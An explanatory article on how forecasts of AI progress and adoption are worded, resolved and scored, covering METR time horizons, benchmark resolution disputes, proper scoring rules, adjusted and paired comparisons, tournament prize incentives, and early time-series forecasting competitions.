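# Comparing Forecasts of AI Capability and Adoption: Tournaments, Panels, Backtests and Scorekeeping

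## What is being forecast, by whom, and why the forecasts are hard to compare

AI forecasting means making predictions, tied to specific dates, about how well AI systems will perform, which milestones they will reach, and how widely people and firms will use them. Large infrastructure investments and much policy debate depend on the pace of AI progress, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Researchers disagree widely about that pace.

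To judge whose predictions deserve trust, we need predictions that later events can settle. These are usually written as forecast questions, which ask about a future fact and set a date and a rule for deciding the answer. After that date, someone applies the rule to determine the answer. Forecasters call this step resolution. Much of the difficulty in comparing forecasters starts with these rules, before anyone computes a score.

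### Capability, events and adoption

Most forecasts of capability concern benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers five of them. Four are scored by the percentage of tasks a system solves. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems from real projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and OSWorld has 361 everyday computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and Cybench takes its tasks from professional hacking competitions. The fifth, RE-Bench, has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, each with its own measure of success. Its makers rescale each result so that 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the score of human experts, then average the results. A system that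 outperforms the experts can therefore score above 1.

That ceiling makes most benchmarks poorly suited to long-range forecasts. Scores rise more slowly as systems near the top of a test, and researchers introduce a harder one. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, whose lead author later co-wrote the harder Humanity's Last Exam. There is no obvious way to convert a score on one into a score on the other.

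The time horizon puts capability on a scale without a fixed top. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, defines it in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs the AI system on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that links a task's length to the chance of success. In Nguyen and Fithian's notation, METR's original curve is

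log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

where t is the human time, p is the chance of success, α rises with the system's ability, and β sets how fast success falls off each time the task doubles in length. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 0.8 the left side is about 1.39, and the horizon shrinks to 2^((α − 1.39)/β). If β were 0.7, the 80% horizon would be about a quarter of the 50% one, so a forecast of "METR's time horizon" means little until the forecaster names the percentage.

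A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the system runs, though people often confuse the two. METR's agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than humans do. The humans in the comparison resemble new hires or freelancers without prior knowledge of the project, and the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

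The research institute Epoch AI merges scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (37 benchmarks, according to Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*). The index draws on item-response theory, a branch of statistics that jointly estimates how hard the test items are and how able the test-takers are. Nguyen and Fithian note that the index's points are harder to interpret because they aren't tied to an outside unit such as human hours. Some analysts convert between index points and METR's time horizons. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise in the index went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon among the systems METR had measured.

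Other forecasts concern whether an event will happen. In February 2022 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky exchanged probabilities that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano gave about 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. Manifold turned their exchange into a public question, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Christiano also gave 4% to a related event, an AI solving the contest's hardest problem. One event can happen without the other. In 2025 AI systems reached gold, but all of them failed problem 6, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

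Some forecasts are about what a company will declare. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, set four risk levels, from low to critical, for each of four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. Forecasters estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise the level in each area during 2025. They therefore had to predict both what the systems could do and what the company would decide to disclose.

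Human-level AI is the event with the most varied definitions. In the AI Digest survey that Epoch AI analysed, it meant machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which seems to include robots. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the same survey's milestone as superiority at every *cognitive* task. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a different panel, defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Median years under different definitions are forecasts of different events, so they do not conflict.

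Adoption forecasts cover the share of firms or people who use AI (the adoption rate), the number of users of a product, and the revenue of AI companies. Definitions matter as much here. If a company's monthly revenue rises steadily from $1 billion in January to $2 billion in December, it takes in $18 billion over the year, but its annualized revenue in December, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, is $24 billion. The starting figure can also be inaccurate. AI Digest gave forecasters a combined baseline of $4.7 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2024, which used an OpenAI figure from August. Epoch AI later estimated about $6.4 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic alone at the end of that year.

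### The forecasters

Superforecasters are generalists with strong forecasting records. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on the panel known as LEAP, limits the term to people who either finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran in the 2010s, or forecast very accurately on the public site Good Judgment Open. They earned that standing mostly on geopolitical questions, so their skill at forecasting AI needs to be tested. Domain experts work on the subject professionally but often have no forecasting record. LEAP surveys both groups in regular waves, along with members of the general public for comparison. Its experts come from AI science, industry, policy research and economics.

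Online crowds are self-selected. Anyone can enter a prediction on Metaculus, a forecasting site that combines the entries into one aggregate forecast. The crowd can be tiny. Three to five people had forecast on the questions in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI progress, drew 421 people to its 2025 survey, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters of them reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected human-level machines by 2030. The survey's aggregate is the median of the forecasters' own medians and reflects the leanings of that audience.

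In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out only if an event happens, so a share's price is a rough probability. Manifold, which uses a play currency called mana, has a market that splits the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score of 2026 into ranges. At one point traders put 28% on the range from 170 to 175 and 26% on 175 to 180. Together, the prices for all the ranges form a probability distribution, which gives more information than a single median.

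Scenario writers tell a connected story about the future, with dates and quantities. The best-known example is AI 2027, from the AI Futures Project, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. Its writers also answer ordinary surveys, so their forecasts can be compared directly with other people's. A scenario contains many linked predictions, so a reader has to pick out the checkable ones before grading it.

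Analysts who use statistical trend models rely mainly on past data. To forecast a time horizon, they typically plot its logarithm against release dates, fit a straight line and extend it. If the record horizon goes from 4 hours 49 minutes to 19 hours in a year, it has grown 3.94-fold, or 1.98 doublings, which is about one every six months. Analysts must still judge whether the trend will continue. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimated recent growth at ten-fold a year, against roughly three-fold before 2024, but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

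### One question from wording to resolution

Suppose that in January the organisers of a forecasting tournament ask, "What will be the best reported score on benchmark X by 31 December?" On 15 December a company announces that its newest public model solved 78% of the tasks in one attempt each, and 84% when the model tried every task eight times and a program kept the best try. On 28 December a rival reports 88% from a system that nobody outside the company can use. On 10 January an independent laboratory tests the public model and gets 74%. A forecaster who answered 75% was nearly right or 13 points off, depending on which score the organisers count, and they may not have decided that in advance.

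Whether the 88% counts depends on which systems are eligible. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, a real counterpart of the invented question, follows AI Digest's rules and admits any AI system that operates within realistic deployment constraints and has no unfair advantage over the humans in the comparison. The rules don't explicitly require a public release, but they do cap the cost of a run's computing at what it would cost to pay a person to do the same work. AI Digest spelled out the calculation for the 2026 survey. If four tasks would cost $50, $100, $200 and $800 in human labour and a system solves three of them, the budget is $350 for the cheapest three, plus $200 (the cost of the most expensive of those three) for the failed task. A $700 run would exceed that $550 budget and would not count.

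Whether the 84% counts depends on which tools a question allows. AI Digest permits supporting software but rules out automatically grading several outputs and submitting the best, reasoning that human programmers have no such grader. A question writer interested in the most a system can do under any conditions could reasonably allow it, but forecasters would then be predicting a different quantity.

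Forecasts also depend on whose test results count, because developers and outside evaluators often get different results from the same model. On FrontierMath, AI Digest showed forecasters a starting figure of roughly 25% from OpenAI's own tests of its o3 model, but the organisers settled the question using Epoch AI's results, in which o3's highest score was 18.7%. Reported scores can also cover only part of a benchmark. One Manifold trader complained that OpenAI had published SWE-bench Verified results on 477 of the 500 tasks. A model that solves 382 of the 477 scores 80.1%, or 76.4% if the 23 missing tasks count as failures. The RE-Bench question concerned the original seven tasks, but the score that settled it covered five.

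The 74% figure came ten days after the deadline. That matters only if the deadline applies to the step that was late, which could be the model's release, the test or the publication. Real questions about the same quantity differ on this. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* counts what METR has measured by the end of the year. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* counts models released by 31 August and allows two more months for measurement. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, which copies AI Digest's wording, lets the person who resolves the question decide whether to include a late measurement. A model released before a deadline may be measured after it or not at all, because METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation and skips some models.

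Even careful rules require some judgement. When traders argued over whether a new model could win "gold" by solving the previous year's olympiad problems, Christiano, a party to the original wager, ruled that the system had to exist before the contest. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes the final decisions on AI Digest's 2026 questions. For 2025, when he also chose the scoring method, he kept any forecasts of his own anonymous on the leaderboard. Some questions become impossible to resolve. After OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, the organisers could not settle the question about it either way.

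### Obstacles to comparison

Five obstacles recur whenever someone tries to rank forecasters of AI.

- Forecasters answer different questions: for 2026, LEAP's panel predicted METR's longest 80% horizon, Manifold's traders the longest 50% horizon, and AI Digest's respondents the speed of doubling.
- They answer on different dates, and later forecasters know more: in the 2025 survey 138 people forecast before OpenAI announced o3 and 275 after it, by which time the best reported FrontierMath score had jumped from 2% to 24%.
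- Few questions have resolved, and AI Digest's 2025 survey had only eleven, whereas telling events that happen 70% of the time from events that happen 60% of the time takes on the order of eighty independent cases.
- The measures change while forecasts are open: METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and a later correction, in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.
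- Companies hold systems and data that outsiders cannot see: when METR examined progress inside Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

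## How forecasts are scored so that the comparison is fair

Once a forecast question has an answer, a scoring rule turns each forecast into a number. For the comparison to be fair, the rule must reward forecasters for stating what they believe, and the forecasters must have the same information and answer the same questions. Statisticians developed rules that reward honest forecasts decades ago, but most of the trouble in AI forecasting comes from differences in information and questions.

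### Yes-or-no questions

Let p be the stated probability that an event will happen, and let o be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two standard scores are

Brier score = (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the outcome that occurred)

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, although some organisers drop the minus sign from the logarithmic score so that higher is better. A forecaster who says 70% gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 on every question, which is a useful reference point.

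Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 70% but is free to state any p. Their expected Brier score is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

The squared term is smallest, at zero, when p = 0.7, so exaggeration and timidity both cost something on average. The remaining 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no honest or dishonest answer removes it. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give the general definition: a scoring rule is proper if nobody can expect a better score than by reporting the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. The plain distance between p and o is not, as the expected scores of our 70% believer show:

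| Stated probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

If forecasts are scored by plain distance from the outcome, a forecaster who thinks an event is likely but not certain gets the best expected score by answering 100%. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed a "Brier Index", equal to (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, and at first described it as strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. They corrected this in March 2026 because the index reduces to plain distance on a single question. The distortion nearly vanishes by ten independent questions, and the index ranks forecasters as the Brier score does if organisers compute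 it from each forecaster's average Brier score.

The logarithmic score is much harsher on misplaced certainty. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses an extra 2.3 if wrong. This becomes a problem when organisers resolve questions wrongly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple model in which organisers record a fixed share η of answers backwards and true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In this model, even a forecaster who knows every true probability improves their score by never going below 2η/(1 + 2η) or above 1 minus that value. With 2% of answers wrong, that means staying between about 4% and 96%.

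Brier scores have a different weakness. Questions about rare events barely affect the average. Paleka and colleagues imagine fifty questions with a 50% base rate and fifty with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the 50% questions averages 0.125. A forecaster who has no insight into the rare events but cuts the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better (lower) average of about 0.10.

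Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, helps diagnose forecasters' errors but is a poor way to rank forecasters. In another of their examples, someone gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The observer's calibration looks worse because one in five front-runners won, when a 10% forecast implies one in ten. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the observer first, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

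### Forecasts of a number

Most forecasts of AI capability concern a quantity, so the forecast is a whole distribution. Write F(z) for the stated probability that the result will be z or lower, and y for the result. The continuous ranked probability score is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the result is at or below z and 0 otherwise. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains the formula as a Brier score added up over every threshold: will the benchmark score be at most 70, at most 71, and so on. The CRPS is in the same units as the quantity. For a forecaster who gives one number and no uncertainty, it is simply the distance from the result, as *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes.

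For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has an exact solution. If the result is x,

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (x − μ)/σ

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution lying below z, and φ(z) is the height of its curve at z.

Suppose a benchmark resolves at 80.9%, and normally distributed forecasts are scored with the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better. One forecaster predicted 88 with a standard deviation of 4, so z = (80.9 − 88)/4 = −1.775 and the score is 4 × (1.640 + 0.165 − 0.564), or about 5.0. A second forecaster also predicted 88, but with a standard deviation of 12, and scores about 4.4. A third predicted 84 with a standard deviation of 10 and scores about 2.7.

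*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) describes how to split such a score into a penalty for spread and a penalty for predicting too high or too low. For a normal forecast, the spread penalty is the score the forecast would get if the result equalled its mean, about 0.234σ.

| Forecast | Charge for spread | Charge for aiming too high | CRPS |
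|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 88, standard deviation 4 | 0.93 | 4.03 | 4.96 |
| Mean 88, standard deviation 12 | 2.80 | 1.63 | 4.43 |
| Mean 84, standard deviation 10 | 2.34 | 0.38 | 2.72 |

Almost all of the narrow forecaster's penalty comes from being confident in the wrong place. The wide forecaster is penalised 2.80 for spread, but that spread cuts the penalty for misplaced confidence by more than half. Neither could have done well with a centre of 88, where even the best possible spread (about 8.5) scores 4.2. The third forecaster wins mainly by having a better centre, and also beats a point forecast of 84, which would have scored 3.1.

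One result can't show whether the narrow forecaster was overconfident or unlucky. If the benchmark had resolved at 87, the narrow forecast would have scored 1.0 and the wide one 2.8.

The logarithmic score also works for numeric forecasts, using the height of the forecast's curve at the result instead of a probability. It ranks these three forecasters in the same order as CRPS does, but the choice of score matters more when the result is unexpected. If the benchmark had resolved at 60, the narrow and wide forecasts would have had CRPS values of 25.7 and 21.3, but logarithmic scores of 26.8 and 6.1. A gap that large on one question could decide a tournament. Metaculus limits such penalties by adding a thin uniform layer to every forecast curve.

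Many surveys of AI forecasters collect only a few percentiles. Organisers can score these with the pinball loss, a penalty that grows with the distance between a stated percentile and the result, and is larger when the result falls on the side the forecaster considered less likely. In the version Bosse and colleagues use, the penalty for a 90th percentile is 2 if the result is 10 points below it and 18 if the result is 10 points above it. The average over many evenly spaced percentiles approximates the CRPS. If a survey collects only medians, its organisers can't reward forecasters for judging their uncertainty well.

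### Quantities that grow by multiplication

If METR reports a time horizon of 20 hours, forecasts of 10 and 40 hours are both wrong by a factor of two. But if they are scored by absolute difference, their errors are 10 and 20 hours, so the lower forecast looks twice as good.

If we score logarithms instead, both errors are ln 2, or 0.69. The score then also tests the growth rate each person expected. If the horizon was 5 hours when the two people made their forecasts, it then doubled twice, while one of them expected one doubling and the other expected three. Bosse and colleagues show that, in general, the error on the log scale equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. On the ordinary scale, people who underestimate growth are always penalized less than people who overestimate it by the same amount. For AI, that would favor people who expect a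 slowdown, and whether growth will slow is one of the main things forecasters disagree about.

The scale also determines how much each question counts toward the average score. A well-calibrated forecaster whose standard deviation is 30% of the expected value should expect a CRPS of about 8.5 on a $50 billion revenue question and 0.17 on a $1 billion one, so the larger company would dominate the average. On the log scale, the two questions have about equal weight.

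Converting forecasts and outcomes to a log scale keeps the score proper because it changes the quantity before scoring, whereas the Brier Index changes the score afterwards. The choice of scale can still change the ranking of models, as it did when Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub on a log scale. Models were penalised more for missing the start of an upswing and less for missing a downturn. Organisers should therefore fix the scale before they see results. A log scale suits time horizons, revenue and user numbers, but not a benchmark near its ceiling, because 96% and 98% are almost the same on a log scale even though the second system fails half as often.

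### Forecasts made on different dates

Someone who forecasts in December has an advantage over someone who forecast in January, and no scoring formula removes it. Data from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running test of language models, show how much difference even ten days can make. The test releases 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction platforms, and the model can usually see the platform's price from ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared that price with the price on the due date across 3,175 resolved questions. The older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, so ten days of news cut the error by about 9%. On AI questions a single announcement can matter far more, as OpenAI's unveiling of o3 did for forecasts of FrontierMath.

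The simplest remedy is to collect everyone's forecasts at the same moment. Metaculus calls the resulting score a spot score. For questions that stay open for months, Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over the whole time the question is open, and each prediction counts until the forecaster changes it. In its example, a question is open for five days and resolves yes. The forecaster makes no prediction on the first day, then predicts 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the last. On a scale where a 50% forecast scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100, the daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, which average 27.

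Averaging scores over time can reward inflated early forecasts on questions of the form "will this happen before 2030?", which are common in AI forecasting. Such a question can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the end. If the average covered only the days until resolution, a forecaster could gain by starting near 100%, since any early resolution must be a yes, and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus prevents this by scoring every day between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zero.

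Late forecasters can also copy the crowd's combined forecast, which is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. Metaculus therefore hides it for an initial period on many tournament questions. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, so its good score on those questions was only weak evidence of its own judgement.

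### Forecasters who answered different questions

*An IRT forecasting model* points out that an average Brier score depends heavily on which events a forecaster chose. Someone who knows the exact chance of every event expects a score of 0.0475 if they answer only questions with a 5% chance of yes, and 0.25 if they answer only coin-flips. For this reason, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) warns against directly comparing o3's score of 0.135 on one set of questions with the 0.149 and 0.121 that human crowds scored on others.

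If the forecasters share enough questions, we can discard the rest and compare them directly. If they share only some, we can score each person against whoever else answered the same question. The Metaculus Peer score does this by taking the forecaster's logarithmic score, subtracting the average of everyone else's, and multiplying by 100, with the sign set so that higher is better. Say three people give an event 80%, 60% and 40%, and it happens. Their Peer scores are +49, +6 and −55, which sum to zero. A hard question lowers everyone's logarithmic score, so its difficulty largely cancels out, but a forecaster can still do well by answering questions that attract weak rivals.

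ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score. For questions from prediction platforms, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the due date. Suppose the market gave an event a 90% chance and it didn't happen. The difficulty is 0.81, so a forecaster who said 80% has a bad raw score of 0.64 but an adjusted score of −0.17, better than the market. On an easier question, the market said 5%, another forecaster said 20%, and the event didn't happen. That forecaster's raw score of 0.04 is good, but the adjusted score is +0.0375, worse than the market. Questions generated from public data series have no market price, so ForecastBench fits a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question, and uses the question's number as the difficulty.

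Dominus reports simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the ranking of forecasters by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with their true ranking. The correlation was 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters, who forecast in July 2024, had no questions in common, so the adjustment compares them only through models that shared questions with each. The method also assumes that beating the market is equally hard on every question. Dominus found that when a question was harder for the market, the average forecaster's Brier score rose by only about two thirds as much as the market's. Forecasters who face hard questions therefore get some unearned credit, although Dominus put the effect at only 0.0006 for the superforecasters' questions.

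A published score can change without any change in skill. The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their adjusted score hadn't changed. The index fell because ForecastBench calculates it by adding the average difficulty of all its market questions back to the adjusted score, and the questions had become harder.

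### Questions that move together

Suppose a tournament asks forecasters to predict the year's best scores on four benchmarks, and in December one company releases a much stronger model that sets the record on all of them. Anyone who expected the release does well on all four questions, so the four results are close to one piece of evidence about forecasting skill.

We can put a number on this. If the gap between two forecasters' scores has a correlation of ρ between any two questions, then n questions are worth

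n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Four questions with ρ = 0.9 are worth 1.08. As n grows the formula approaches 1/ρ, a ceiling that *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives for repeated sampling from AI models. With ρ = 0.5, even a thousand questions count for less than two. Real tests can come close to this extreme. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, has many questions built from the same underlying rules. Correlation shrank its effective size by a factor of about 40, to around 130 questions, and widened the margin of error on a 75% score from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

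Metaculus gives less weight to questions it judges highly correlated. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own start and resolution dates, so that no single event affects every question. For AI, that would mean collecting forecasts for years, across many model releases, and few tournaments have run that long.

### Testing whether a gap is more than luck

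Two forecasters almost never get identical average scores, so we need to know how large a gap chance could produce. In a simulation that Lu cites, a forecaster who added noise to the true probabilities beat one who knew them exactly in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

The key step is to compare scores question by question. Here are invented CRPS results for two forecasters, A and B:

| Question | A | B | A's advantage |
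|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.2 |

If we treat the two columns as unrelated samples, the standard error of the gap is 2.9, so a gap of 1.2 could easily be due to chance. But most of the variation arises because some questions were harder than others for both. A paired test uses only the last column, which reduces the standard error to 0.34. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.3 to 2.1, so A's advantage is probably real. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formulas for paired comparisons of AI models, including the case where questions come in related groups.

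The bootstrap reaches a similar answer without assuming a bell curve. A computer draws at random from the five advantages five times, allowing repeats, and averages the draws. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages. If questions 2 and 4 both depended on the same model release, the computer should draw them together or not at all, because otherwise it counts one surprise as two. With as few as five questions, the bootstrap tends to give a range that is too narrow, and grouping questions leaves even fewer units to draw from. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026), which tests forecasts of the US economy, uses both a paired test and a bootstrap that draws blocks of four neighbouring targets. Its 70 overlapping targets amount to about twenty independent observations.

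In spring 2026, Metaculus used the paired approach to compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 shared questions. It chose the bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared ones couldn't affect the selection. The bots' average head-to-head score was −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals were ahead on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Since the interval contains zero, the test did not show that the professionals were better. Metaculus stressed that it did not show the teams were equal either, because the interval also contains gaps large enough to matter.

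The same caution applies to ForecastBench. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports bootstrap p-values for the null hypothesis that a system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are compatible with parity, and also with modest differences in either direction.

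A long leaderboard can also mislead, because some entrants will look good by chance. Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast had intervals entirely on the side of beating the market, and about two entries would be expected to do so by luck alone. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found no entry demonstrably better than the market and 442 demonstrably worse. Dominus still thinks the two leaders deserve separate attention, because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

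### Prizes for first place

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. But tournaments usually reward finishing first. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) observes that organisers rarely pay forecasters their proper scores outside experiments, and that prizes reserved for the top ranks encourage forecasters to take big risks.

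Paleka and colleagues show why with a hidden coin. Before the contest, someone secretly flips a fair coin. Every event then has a 2/3 chance of happening if the coin landed heads and a 1/3 chance if it landed tails. For AI, the hidden coin might be whether a leading company releases its next large model before the deadline. An honest forecaster doesn't know how the coin landed, so they say 50% on every question. Two gamblers each bet on one side of the coin, one saying 2/3 on every question and the other 1/3.

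The honest forecaster's expected logarithmic score, where lower is better, is 0.69 per question whichever way the coin falls. A gambler scores 0.64 after guessing right and 0.87 after guessing wrong, for an average of 0.75, so honesty is the better strategy under the proper score. But in every contest one of the two gamblers has guessed right, and with enough questions that gambler almost surely finishes ahead of the honest forecaster. Each gambler therefore wins about half the contests, and the honest forecaster wins almost none despite being the best calibrated.

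Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who deliberately arranged the answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. A contestant can also improve their chance of winning by moving away from rivals' forecasts, even when the questions are unrelated. The top-ranked forecaster in a large contest is therefore probably less skilled than the score suggests, and the risk of overrating the winner is greatest when a few events decide most of the questions.

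Metaculus divides prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total Peer score, and pays nothing for a negative total. It describes the method as essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions. The expected value of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the formula rewards variance as well as skill. Over many independent questions, luck averages out and skill dominates. If all the questions depend on one model release, adding more doesn't reduce the role of luck, and forecasters still have an incentive to gamble.

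## What time-series forecasting competitions taught

Time-series forecasting has the longest record of using fair scoring to settle arguments that theory leaves open. A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales. Since the 1970s, researchers have taken large collections of series, hidden the last part of each, and checked how well different methods predicted it. Several results contradicted what leading statisticians expected.

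### Simple methods win the early contests

The methods at the centre of the dispute are easy to describe. A naive forecast repeats the last value. Naive 2 strips out the seasonal pattern, repeats the last adjusted value and puts the pattern back. Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running level and updates it after each observation:

new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old level

The forecast for every future period is the current level. With α = 0.3, the latest value counts for 30%, the one before it for 21%, and the one before that for about 15%.

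Many statisticians of the time preferred the Box-Jenkins approach, in which an analyst studies each series, picks an ARIMA model, and revises it until it fits well. ARIMA models predict a value from earlier values and earlier forecast errors.

In 1974 Paul Newbold and Clive Granger compared methods on 106 series and found that averaging the forecasts of different methods improved accuracy. Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* describes the reaction at the Royal Statistical Society, where one discussant called combined methods "non-starters". Another, Maurice Priestley, reasoned that averaging could help only if the Box-Jenkins model was inadequate, because the right model would already be optimal. His argument holds if one of the candidate models generated the data, but Hyndman thinks real data are too complicated for that.

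Simple arithmetic shows why averaged forecasts are hard to beat. Suppose one method forecasts sales of 70 and another forecasts 90. If sales turn out to be 78, the methods miss by 8 and 12, while their average, 80, misses by 2. If sales turn out to be 95, the methods miss by 25 and 5, and the average misses by 15, the mean of the two errors. The error of an average forecast is never larger than the mean error of the methods in it, and it is smaller whenever they err on opposite sides. The best single method can still be more accurate than the average, but forecasters rarely know beforehand which method that is.

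Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon followed in 1979 with 111 series and many more methods. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that, on average, Naive 2 was 1.4% more accurate than Box-Jenkins and simple exponential smoothing was 2.61% more accurate. The discussion turned personal this time, with Chris Chatfield suspecting that the result reflected the analysts' skill, since they were "more at home with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins". Makridakis and Hibon recommended that he read some psychological research on bias.

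Chatfield had a point, because a good method can fail in clumsy hands. Makridakis and Hibon answered it in 1982 with the first M competition (M for Makridakis), in which other forecasters could submit their own forecasts. It covered 1,001 yearly, quarterly and monthly series from economics, industry and demography. Hyndman says anyone could enter. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021), in *The future of forecasting competitions*, recall a smaller affair, with seven participants whom the organiser knew and invited by telephone or post. It had four main findings:

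- Complex statistical methods don't necessarily forecast better than simple ones.
- The ranking of methods changes with the error measure.
- Combined forecasts are, on average, more accurate than the methods they combine.
- The accuracy of a method depends on how far ahead it forecasts.

The contest largely confirmed the 1979 results, this time with outsiders taking part. Hyndman credits it with turning researchers' attention from the mathematical properties of models to the quality of their forecasts. But Fildes (2020) writes in *Learning from Forecasting Competitions* that theoretical econometricians and time-series statisticians had taken almost no notice of it by 1995, and that later citations show the same neglect.

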